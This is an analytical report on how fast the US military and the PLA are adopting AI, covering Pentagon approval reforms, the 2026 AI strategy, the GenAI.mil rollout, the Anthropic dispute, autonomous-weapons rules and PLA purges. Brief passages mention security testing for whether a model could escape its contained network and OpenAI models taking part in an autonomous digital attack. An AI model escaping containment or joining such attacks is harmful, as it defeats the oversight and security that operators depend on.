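Congress also required department-wide deadlines for these approvals in Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The section provides for faster review and appeals when an application stalls, and it requires officials to justify delays in writing. The Pentagon must also report to Congress twice a year on its approvals and denials and on the qualifications of the people who make them. Of all the reforms Carroll reviews, this is the only one that holds officials accountable for delays. The section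 doesn't bind the intelligence agencies, and a deadline may do little for a company that is still looking for an official to take its application.

Other reforms concern buying rather than security. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan an overhaul of its purchasing, and on November 7 Hegseth issued one memo on acquisition and another on how the services set joint requirements. The acquisition memo and the 2026 act both put related programs under a portfolio acquisition executive, who can more easily move money and effort away from a failing program. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Sean Courtney, a Navy officer who studies purchasing, distinguishes between Hegseth's mandate for speed and the binding provisions of the act. The act is harder to undo, because a later secretary can withdraw a memo but only Congress can repeal a law.

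GAO found in both 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms that also promised speed. Most of the weapon programs that GAO reviewed in 2026 reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most had not replaced the staff they lost. New rules will not save much time if there are fewer people to apply them.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on January 9, 2026. It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It centers on seven "pace-setting projects," several of which involve AI agents that work like coding agents but on tasks other than software.

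| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Pair elite units with technology companies to test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents that support commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Use AI to improve simulations and link them more closely to development and operations |
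| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give all three million personnel leading American models, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out a quick and secure way to build AI agents for office tasks |

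Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the undersecretary for research and engineering. The first demonstrations with the units or offices that would take over the product were due within six months, by early July.

Hegseth ordered every military department, combatant command and defense agency to choose, within 30 days, at least three projects to quickly follow the first seven. The Pentagon's AI office ranks all the projects by speed and impact. This is meant to address a common problem at the Pentagon, in which one command runs a successful trial and the others ignore it. But the deadline covers only naming the projects, and whether commands finish them depends on how hard the leadership pushes.

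The AI office must arrange with suppliers for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline must be a main criterion in future purchases, so a company that cannot update its product quickly should find it harder to win a contract.

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a law and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Hegseth also described a "SWAT team" in the research and engineering office with the same power, according to Air University. The board can't waive the law behind the authority to operate or supply more authorizing officials. But many of the delays Carroll describes come from habit and local rules, such as unwritten expectations and incompatible forms, and the board could waive some of these. If it considered problems only at its monthly meetings, a blocked model could wait most of its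 30 days for the next one.

The strategy also requires any office that refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may have their funding reviewed. The AI office has to measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and funding increases will depend largely on those measures. A usage target is easy to meet by getting people to log in, so whether the money goes to useful projects will depend heavily on how well the office measures the effect on missions.

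There is some evidence that the Pentagon is carrying out the strategy. It has moved its AI office under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes of the AI office said in May that the move had made AI a clear priority (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). The Pentagon has also launched the Agent Network, which pairs combatant commands with AI companies. Stanley has credited a new data platform with bringing commanders dozens of extra data feeds during the campaign against Iran.

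All of these accounts come from the officials in charge. GAO's audit of AI purchases covers contracts only up to February 2025, so it can't show whether the strategy is working. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers enforcement the hardest part. If officials can't make programs share data and accept each other's security approvals, the institute expects "pockets of excellence" rather than an advantage for the whole department.

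### How long ChatGPT took

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil is one of the few cases with clear dates. The Pentagon and OpenAI had a partnership and a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The portal opened on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would provide a custom version for unclassified work. Work on that version began the same month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

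In June, OpenAI expected to launch ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in "early July," Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. ChatGPT Mil went live on August 31, about eight weeks later than expected and 203 days after the February announcement. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, joined the portal the same day, almost nine months after the Pentagon signed the agreement for it, around the time the portal opened.

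Much of the work was building a separate, secure version. A former defense official told Nextgov/FCW that preparing such a model is "arduous." The Pentagon has to find computing capacity, track users and their security permissions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it to do. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which the model runs. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could enter that environment or the model could get out of it.

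If the US fielding delay was these 203 days, or 6.7 months, and the developer gap was three months, the PLA would have fielded a comparable model first only if its own delay was less than about 3.7 months. This estimate is rough because the fielding delay should run from a model's public release, and the Pentagon did not identify in its announcements which GPT model it received. If OpenAI installed a recent model just before the launch, that model was much less than 203 days old when users got it. They had also been able to use Gemini since December. The case is better evidence of how long the Pentagon takes to admit a new supplier than of how old its models are.

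Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that they could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by August 4, through a commercial product that had already passed the government's standard security review for cloud services. The Pentagon wanted a separate version because its staff would give the model sensitive information. Some of the extra time therefore went to added protection, though the public record doesn't show how much.

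If the Pentagon can now update ChatGPT Mil as quickly as Kessel Run updated its software, the 30-day target is realistic for that product. The premise that the US military will stay slow would then be true for new suppliers but not for new models from existing ones. The next few releases from OpenAI and Google will test this better than the first approval did. The launch is very little evidence about AI in combat, since officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the portal's models for fighting.

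### Dependence on a few companies

In 2025 the Pentagon gave AI contracts to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and officials planned to put models from all four on its AI portal. On August 31, the portal had models from the other three companies but not Anthropic's Claude, because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use it.

In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use any AI it bought for any lawful purpose. The January strategy made that position general policy by rejecting models whose usage policies "may limit lawful military applications" and requiring officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract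 for AI services within 180 days. OpenAI said in its February announcement that its safeguards would support "all lawful uses."

The dispute became public in January, when Hegseth criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars." In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, by the end of September at the latest, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued in March. In late August a federal district judge ruled the Pentagon's actions unlawful.

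The dispute could slow adoption in two ways. First, the military has to replace a model that people already rely on, and the replacement has to be connected, tested and approved. According to the account Steckler cites, Claude had greatly increased the number of targets that the US military could process each day, so the order to remove it affected one of the military's most successful uses of AI. Second, the American lead matters to the Pentagon only if it can use the leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best publicly available model in early December. If the Pentagon cannot use it, its lead over the PLA is shorter than the gap between American and Chinese developers, though the difference is probably small as long as other American companies are close behind.

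A PLA unit running a downloaded model doesn't face this problem and needs the developer only for better models later. The Pentagon could do the same with American open-weight models, but it would have to accept their six-month lag.

The Pentagon's main protection against losing a supplier is having several. An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that would prevent dependence on any single company, and the strategy requires programs to use designs with interchangeable components. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that the 30-day target makes it harder to avoid dependence, because only a few companies can keep supplying the newest models at that speed. GenAI.mil kept growing after it lost one of its four suppliers, but a dispute with two at once would be much more serious.

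### Secure computing and AI Arsenal

The strategy promised every member of the department leading models at all classification levels. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that arrived in August handle only unclassified information, some of it sensitive. Each higher level needs its own computers and approval, and long approvals may leave users with the most sensitive work on older software. Carroll quotes an Amazon employee who said that the company builds the same cloud services for commercial, government, secret and top secret customers, and that long approvals make it harder to give the restricted versions the newest security.

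The Pentagon wants its own computing capacity, and Hegseth has said it will put AI computers on military bases. Mazol's office has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal," a program to build data centers that the government would own and contractors would run. At the conference Harper covered, Mazol said the department also wants capacity in its priority regions and in containers that can travel with troops. The proposal was still before Congress in September, and Mazol called the funding one of his main legislative goals.

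AI Arsenal has to go through the normal budget process. Even if Congress approves it soon, the data centers must still be built, supplied with power and chips, and given security approval. Until then, the shortage of secure computing will hold back planning and targeting the most, because they depend on classified data.

### Whether less testing will slow adoption later

The strategy accepts more risk in return for speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove blockers. Stanley has said that his office aims to get a product 80 percent right, find out what is broken and keep fixing it. That approach is sensible for software that drafts letters, but if the software recommends targets, users may discover the remaining faults when a strike hits the wrong place.

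A rushed launch can also make people suspicious. When GenAI.mil opened, staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI," and at least one senior Army official and the people in that office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. That confusion cleared up quickly, but a serious failure in combat would be harder to recover from, because commanders might stop trusting the software and Congress might restrict it. Steckler makes a similar argument about trust.

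The Pentagon could approve AI faster without weakening testing by cutting paperwork, because much of the current process tests very little. Carroll describes assessors who know the paperwork but not the technology, and some have asked for documents about physical hardware from companies whose software runs in the cloud. She calls this "compliance theater." The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents that write compliance documents, which could speed up approval but could also produce convincing paperwork about a system that nobody has examined. Carroll would rather use AI to attack each system continuously to find weaknesses.

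The parts of the process that test something are harder to give up. In July, OpenAI models, including one from the GPT-5.6 family, took part in an autonomous digital attack, a few weeks before Kelley reported their release to government users. So it seems reasonable for the National Security Agency to spend time checking whether a model can escape the network meant to contain it.

The best evidence that haste can backfire comes from weapons programs. The Pentagon has a fast route for prototypes and early production that should take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Of the eight current programs that GAO examined for this problem, seven still depend on technology that needs more development. Some programs have finished the route without producing anything that troops could use. These programs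 were supposed to save time by starting early, but many used that time for work they should have done first. AI programs may do better, because software is easier to fix than a missile.

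## Doctrine and control of decisions

The software a military buys depends partly on how its officers expect to fight. The third premise includes the claim that the PLA's doctrine, as well as its buying system, gets AI into units quickly. Supporters say that the PLA has named AI as the basis of the next kind of war, that it wants software to make up for weak officers, and that an authoritarian state may have fewer qualms about autonomous weapons. These arguments explain fairly well why the PLA requests so much AI, but they give much less reason to think that its units will use AI sooner than American units.

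### What the PLA wants AI to do

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. Chinese leaders describe their military's modernization as three overlapping phases. Mechanization brought in modern machines, informatization connects them through networks, and intelligentization adds AI. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." The PLA is now working on informatization and intelligentization at the same time, according to Probasco and colleagues. It wants to collect large amounts of data and have AI analyze it, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

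System destruction warfare is one of two other concepts that describe how the PLA would fight with these tools, and the Pentagon thinks it is probably China's main theory of war. In this theory, a modern military is a network of sensors, communications and command posts, and an attacker who breaks the right links can paralyze it without destroying most of its ships and aircraft. For example, an aircraft carrier that has lost its satellite links and radar planes still has its fighters, but its commander may not know where to send them.

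Under its core concept for fighting, multi-domain precision warfare, the PLA would combine information from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, use AI to help find the weak points in an enemy's system, and strike those points.

| Concept | What the PLA would use AI for | Requests that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligentization | Analyzing data and speeding up decisions at every level | Software to forecast political events and help commanders plan a response |
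| System destruction warfare | Finding the sensors, links and command posts an enemy depends on | Tools to detect US ships and submarines and to counter US space systems |
| Multi-domain precision warfare | Combining data from many sources and matching targets to weapons | A "collaborative tactical cloud" for fire support, and automatic matching of intelligence reports by target location |

The pairings in the last column are approximate because CSET did not sort the requests by concept. Still, the PLA's strong interest in finding American ships, submarines and satellites fits the doctrine of system destruction warfare, which suggests that the doctrine influences spending.

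### Similar aims, different habits of command

The United States has nearly the same technical goal. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for linking sensors from every service and from allies to commanders and weapons, so that a Navy ship could fire at a target found by an Air Force plane. Both militaries want to move faster through what the American colonel John Boyd called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers argue that some PLA projects mirror American programs and that each country's progress spurs the other's.

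The two militaries differ more over who should decide. American doctrine favors "mission command," in which a senior commander sets the goal and the limits and junior commanders work out how to reach it, because the person on the spot often knows more and communications may fail. The PLA keeps more decisions at higher headquarters, and its commanders share authority with political commissars, the Party's officers in each unit.

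This difference could affect which AI each side adopts quickly. Central control suits a single system that shows headquarters the whole battle and assigns tasks to units. It also makes it easier to order everyone to use that system, which is hard to do across the separate American services. Mission command gives an American battalion commander more reason to want her own tools and more freedom to drop bad ones. If Ding is right that the people closest to the work find the best uses for a general-purpose technology, mission command should produce more useful applications, though perhaps also more systems that cannot share data.

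The contrast may shrink as both sides build these networks, because a general who can see every platoon on a screen may be tempted to command platoons himself, even if his doctrine is to delegate.

### Whether doctrine creates steady demand

If doctrine names AI as the next phase of war, an officer who wants money for an AI project does not have to argue that AI matters. Doctrine should also sustain demand for AI. China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017 that called for AI to support military command, and intelligentization is still an official goal nine years later. The Pentagon, by contrast, has announced its efforts under a series of names, including the "Third Offset Strategy" in 2014 and later the Replicator drone initiative.

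The Third Offset, a plan to preserve the American military's edge through new technology, got a great deal of attention in China. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, researchers read all 140 articles they found in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and used software to count words. The articles date from 1988 to 2022 and contain more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most came from people at military institutes, universities and companies.

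The articles mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined. Many treated American programs as a standard for judging China's progress and a model to copy. Chinese interest in the subject took off in 2015 and 2016, after the United States announced the Third Offset and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion of the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that a military could catch up gradually in mechanization and informatization, but that intelligentization was different: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

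The American lead may speed up Chinese adoption by making the PLA anxious. Horowitz warns of the opposite effect in a leading military, which can become complacent.

But urgent articles do not always lead to action. In the oldest of the 140, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang wrote about AI for command decisions, cited rapid American progress and told readers to "have some sense of urgency." Chinese defense writers then showed little interest in the subject for more than 25 years. In 2021, four years after the national plan, three Chinese researchers still called the PLA's use of AI in training "relatively weak."

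The sample probably overstates enthusiasm for AI, because a writer who thinks AI is unimportant is unlikely to put it in a title. The articles are public and do not represent the PLA's official view. They were also published before DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released the models that the PLA now requests, so their description of the military as lagging may be out of date.

American AI programs now have strong official backing too. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay." On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify and improve military drone operations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two months later, officials were still setting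 near-term deadlines to establish it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Doctrine therefore gives the PLA a smaller advantage than it would have a few years ago. The remaining advantage is mostly continuity, because China's leaders have kept the same goal through several rounds of military reform and purges, while a later US president can cancel the June order.

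### Software for officers the leadership doubts

Many militaries want decision-support systems, but Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA also hopes these systems will make up for weak officers. The PLA's own press has complained for years about the "five incapables," meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers also wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it.

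Doubts about officers' abilities are a good explanation of the PLA's demand for AI planning software. A general who doubts his staff may see the software as the quickest fix, since training a generation of officers takes decades and a software contract takes months. An experienced staff may regard it as a convenience. Some of the PLA's requests fit this motive, such as one for a system to help commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major international events. CSET researchers report that PLA officers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model how an enemy would behave.

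An officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to tell whether the software has judged it correctly. He may accept bad advice, or he may stop trusting the system after one embarrassing failure. Officers' weak judgment, which makes the PLA eager to buy these systems, could therefore also make the systems less useful.

The PLA also has less of the information such software needs. It has little recent combat experience and lacks many useful kinds of training data, such as classified pictures of foreign weapons and the electronic signatures of their radars. It can generate data from exercises and simulations, but a system trained on those exercises would learn partly from the decisions of the officers whose judgment it was supposed to improve.

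Some of the software the PLA wants would be hard to check. One request sought a tool to sort reported events by time and place and predict "the future direction of such events." Testers can see whether a targeting program finds a ship, but they may have only one real chance to test a forecast of a foreign government's behavior in a crisis.

Many of these decision-support systems would draw on news, social media and commercial satellite images, so an opponent could feed them false signals. The CSET researchers worry that such deception, or overreliance on the software, could lead commanders to misread an opponent and escalate a conflict. Adopting decision support quickly could therefore make the PLA more dangerous without making it more effective.

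American experience suggests that a military can adopt AI without distrusting its officers. Maven has tens of thousands of users in the US military, which is much more experienced than China's. Experienced officers have their own reasons to want such software, including too many sensor feeds and too few analysts, and they can compare its advice with what they have seen work.

The weakness of its officers probably does push the PLA to experiment with AI systems and buy them. There is no proof that it also leads to routine use, and it may well slow that down. Evidence that less experienced PLA staffs used these systems more than experienced ones did would help settle the question, but outsiders have none.

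### Whether an authoritarian military accepts more autonomy

Trump's June order asserts that America's competitors have deployed AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." The order gives no examples, but there are reasons to take the claim seriously. The PLA faces no independent press or legislature that could investigate a failed weapon, and Chinese companies are less able than Anthropic was to refuse a use they dislike. The PLA has also requested drone swarms that could identify and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks.

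The strongest reason to doubt that China's military will adopt AI faster is the Communist Party's concern with control. Since Mao, its principle has been that "the Party commands the gun," and its leaders keep decisions to themselves. A weapon that chooses its own targets might fire when no senior leader wanted it to, before anyone could intervene. An accidental attack on an American ship near Taiwan could start a war that Xi had not chosen.

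The Party's distrust of its officers could also speed up AI adoption, because software does not take bribes, form factions or hesitate to carry out an order. Having just expelled two of its top generals, the leadership might prefer a missile that follows a program written in Beijing to an officer who uses his own judgment. Central control and autonomous weapons are compatible if headquarters decides when and where to attack and the weapon only has to recognize the target at the end of its flight.

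The Party's fear of losing control is therefore more likely to make the PLA cautious about software that starts or widens a fight than about software that guides a weapon in its last seconds. Both militaries also have the most practical reason to want autonomy for guiding weapons under jamming. If greater tolerance of autonomy gives the PLA an advantage, it is probably in software that picks targets within an operation that people have already ordered.

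Some Chinese strategists have warned against haste. In a Chinese military magazine in 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI would harm the PLA's modernization and that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder." Hu was alarmed about falling behind, but he also wrote that China "can't be eager for quick success." Such doubts persisted after the PLA gained access to better models, as the artillery academy's warning about DeepSeek's risky tactical advice shows.

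However, the Lancaster researchers found that few of the 140 articles expressed this kind of caution and that most urged China to act quickly, so Li and Du are not typical. They also worried that hasty adoption would not work, rather than that it would be immoral or illegal, and better technology could remove that worry.

### What the American rules require

The idea that the PLA accepts autonomy more readily also depends on the assumption that American rules hold the Pentagon back. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems"), which dates from 2012 and took effect in its current form on January 25, 2023.

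Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or groups of targets that a person has chosen. People often call this having a human "in the loop." An operator-supervised weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further human action.

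The directive does not ban any of these categories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and some military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop them if its rivals do. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Department of Defense's announcement of the revision, a system must also perform reliably in realistic tests and comply with the law of war.

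Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need." In 2023 Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, though later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Either no program had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it. If no program had undergone the review, it cannot have delayed many, but it may have discouraged some officers from proposing fully autonomous weapons.

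The wording also leaves commanders considerable freedom. The Arms Control Association criticized the 2023 revision for again leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. The US government has argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

The directive matters even less for software like Maven, because a program that recommends a target to a person is not a weapon system under the directive's definitions. The think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links the steps of targeting as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, some decision-support systems could come under the review for the first time, which could slow their adoption.

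Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed on September 3, and no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write the human-judgment requirement into law in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the provision became law, a defense secretary could no longer remove the requirement by revising a directive.

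Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Hegseth. He fears that a rushed rewrite would weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops or civilians. He also points out that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, leading an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. This risk is larger for the United States than for China, because the American military would fight in Asia largely from other countries' territory. So even if the Pentagon cared only about winning, it would have a reason to test autonomous weapons more carefully.

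### China's position on autonomous weapons

China's public position on autonomous weapons sounds stricter than the American one. At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but did not propose a ban on developing them. Their definition was also very narrow, covering only lethal weapons that operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances, and teach themselves new abilities beyond what people expected.

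Hardly any military would want a weapon like that. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would fall outside the definition. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, China called highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time. As written, this position allows most of what the American directive allows.

The PLA has no known public equivalent of the US Directive 3000.09, which has named categories, required tests and officials who must sign. An unpublished PLA rule could be tighter or looser than the American one, but outsiders can't check. The Chinese government has repeatedly called for international rules on military AI, and *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* treats it as an open question how far its actions will match those calls.

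Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap as the Pentagon puts more AI into its weapons. The United States and China would have the same problem in reaching any agreement, with much less trust between them.

### The Trump–Xi understanding

On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI when they met in Shenzhen that month, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

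Bessent gave both broad and narrow descriptions of the agreement. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. Taken literally, the broad version would rule out a drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its pilot, while the narrow version would allow it because a person would still have ordered the operation.

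The only detailed account comes from Bessent, a member of one delegation who was promoting the trip's results. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Without a published text, "major" and "involved" are undefined, and neither side can verify what the other's software does.

The understanding probably doesn't limit how fast either military adopts AI. On the narrow reading, it forbids something that neither is known to be planning, since both want people to decide when to go to war. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any use of nuclear weapons. Bessent said that competition over AI would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

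The agreement could still be a starting point for something more specific. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that defined the terms, or a Chinese statement repeating Bessent's broader wording, would be the first sign that the agreement might constrain how either side uses autonomous weapons.

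## Officers, political control and combat experience

A military gains little from buying AI if its officers won't use it or its records are too unreliable to train it on. The PLA has not fought a major war for almost fifty years, and Xi has removed most of its senior commanders since 2023. The US military has fought much more recently and has far more data, but its purchasing offices have lost staff, and success may have made some of its habits hard to change.

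### "Peace disease"

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. The PLA's own newspaper complained in 2018 that "peace disease" had infiltrated every corner of the force, as Minnie Chan reported in *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war*.

*Peace Disease*, a November 2026 study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. It is based on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly, and on documents, including translated Chinese ones.

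All six places could end up fighting China or helping someone who is. Their pilots and sailors see how Chinese crews behave at sea and in the air, but not how a Chinese headquarters makes decisions or uses software. The study deliberately looks for weaknesses because, it says, most writing about the PLA dwells on its strengths. It also says that China has improved in almost every area and that any military, including the American one, would face serious trouble in a war with a major power.

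*China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese studies have called the air force's heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style," and that one Chinese scholar found too little "smell of gunpowder" in exercises.

The study's conclusions are about how well the PLA would fight, so any effect on how fast it adopts AI is an inference. Four of the weaknesses seem to matter most for AI.

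A PLA commander shares authority with a political commissar, usually of the same rank. Jones and colleagues think this arrangement risks disagreement and confusion in combat and could limit rapid response. It would also reduce the benefit of AI's speed. Suppose software cuts the time needed to find a target from 30 minutes to 3, but the two officers still take 20 minutes to agree on an attack. The whole process falls from 50 minutes to 23, so finding the target ten times faster makes the process only about twice as fast. The officers could agree beforehand on which targets to strike without discussion, but the Party would then have to delegate the kind of decision it prefers to keep.

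The PLA is also weak at joint operations, in which several services fight together. It has set up standing joint commands over the past decade, which should help, according to the study, but it also needs new institutions and a different culture. Decision-support systems depend on this change, because a better model can't make up for radar tracks that the navy won't share. The American services have a similar problem.

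The PLA could also struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing unplanned targets, such as a missile launcher that has just moved. Observers told the CSIS researchers that the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern finding and tracking, so this weakness probably increases its demand for AI. But a force that rarely hunts moving targets in realistic conditions also records few examples for software to learn from.

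Corruption may do the most direct damage to AI, because it spoils the data. The study lists falsified training certificates, made-up maintenance and logistics books, and false evaluation reports. Software that predicts engine failures, for example, learns from records of inspections and breakdowns. If a unit logs inspections its mechanics never did, the software will treat neglected engines as well maintained and misjudge how often well-maintained engines fail. A planning tool trained on inflated exercise scores would be too optimistic about which attacks succeed. A unit that falsifies scores might also falsify the results of a software trial, so headquarters could buy more of a product that doesn't work.

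Automatic recording could reduce the falsification of records, since a flight computer's log is harder to fake than a paper form. AI projects might therefore lead some units to keep more honest records, but only if headquarters wants them.

### Who has gone

Xi's current purge of the military began in mid-2023 and is the biggest in half a century, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). The most systematic count, from a CSIS database of generals and lieutenant generals, appears in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). It found that the Party had officially purged 36 of these officers since 2022 and that another 65 were missing or possibly purged. These 101 officers had held about half of the PLA's senior positions.

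The larger number is less certain because the researchers inferred it from officers' absence at meetings they should have attended. One missing theater commander, Wang Qiang, later reappeared. But many of the missing officers have probably been removed, since investigations can take up to a year.

Six current or former members of the Central Military Commission had fallen by February 2026:

| Officer | Former post |
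|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe | Defense minister |
| Li Shangfu | Defense minister |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department |

Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission with Xi, made his career as a political officer, so the commission has no general from the operational side of the PLA. Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few senior officers who had seen combat, in the conflicts with Vietnam in 1979 and the 1980s, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. Their combat experience was more than thirty years old, so losing it probably matters less for AI adoption than losing people with the authority to make the services cooperate.

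In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 of its members and alternates, 16 of them from the military. They included Zhao Xiaozhe, a former deputy head of the commission's Science and Technology Commission, and Wang Peng, a former head of its training department, according to *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The Science and Technology Commission promotes new technology in the PLA, and the training department would have to teach troops to use it.

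The purge has also reached the arms industry. In August a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of the defense industry regulator, to ten years in prison for bribery (AsiaOne, *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft*, 2026). In June the Party's discipline body put another senior defense industry official, Bian Zhigang, under investigation (Zhang, *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown*, 2026). *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (Radio Free Asia, 2026) counts four leaders from the nuclear, aerospace and other defense industries among those punished in October, and cites scholars who connect them to Zhang Youxia.

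### Paralysis or a cleanup

Lin and colleagues found that Chinese military activity rose in 2025 in the Taiwan Strait, in the South China Sea and near Japan, which suggests that the purges did not paralyze the PLA. The bureaucracy kept passing down orders, and acting officers filled many of the vacant posts.

Complex exercises suffered more. In 2024 the PLA launched two large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered Beijing. In 2025 its responses took 19 days in April and 12 in December. It also held six exercises with Russia, down from 14 in 2024, and none of them involved several services, compared with four the year before. Exercise numbers vary from year to year, but the delays followed the removal of the commanders responsible for Taiwan, and planning became faster and more orderly after a new commander took over.

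PLA activity in the western Pacific was heavy again in October and November 2026. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, judged that the activity was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. This is consistent with a military that can keep many units busy, but it doesn't show that the PLA could not coordinate them.

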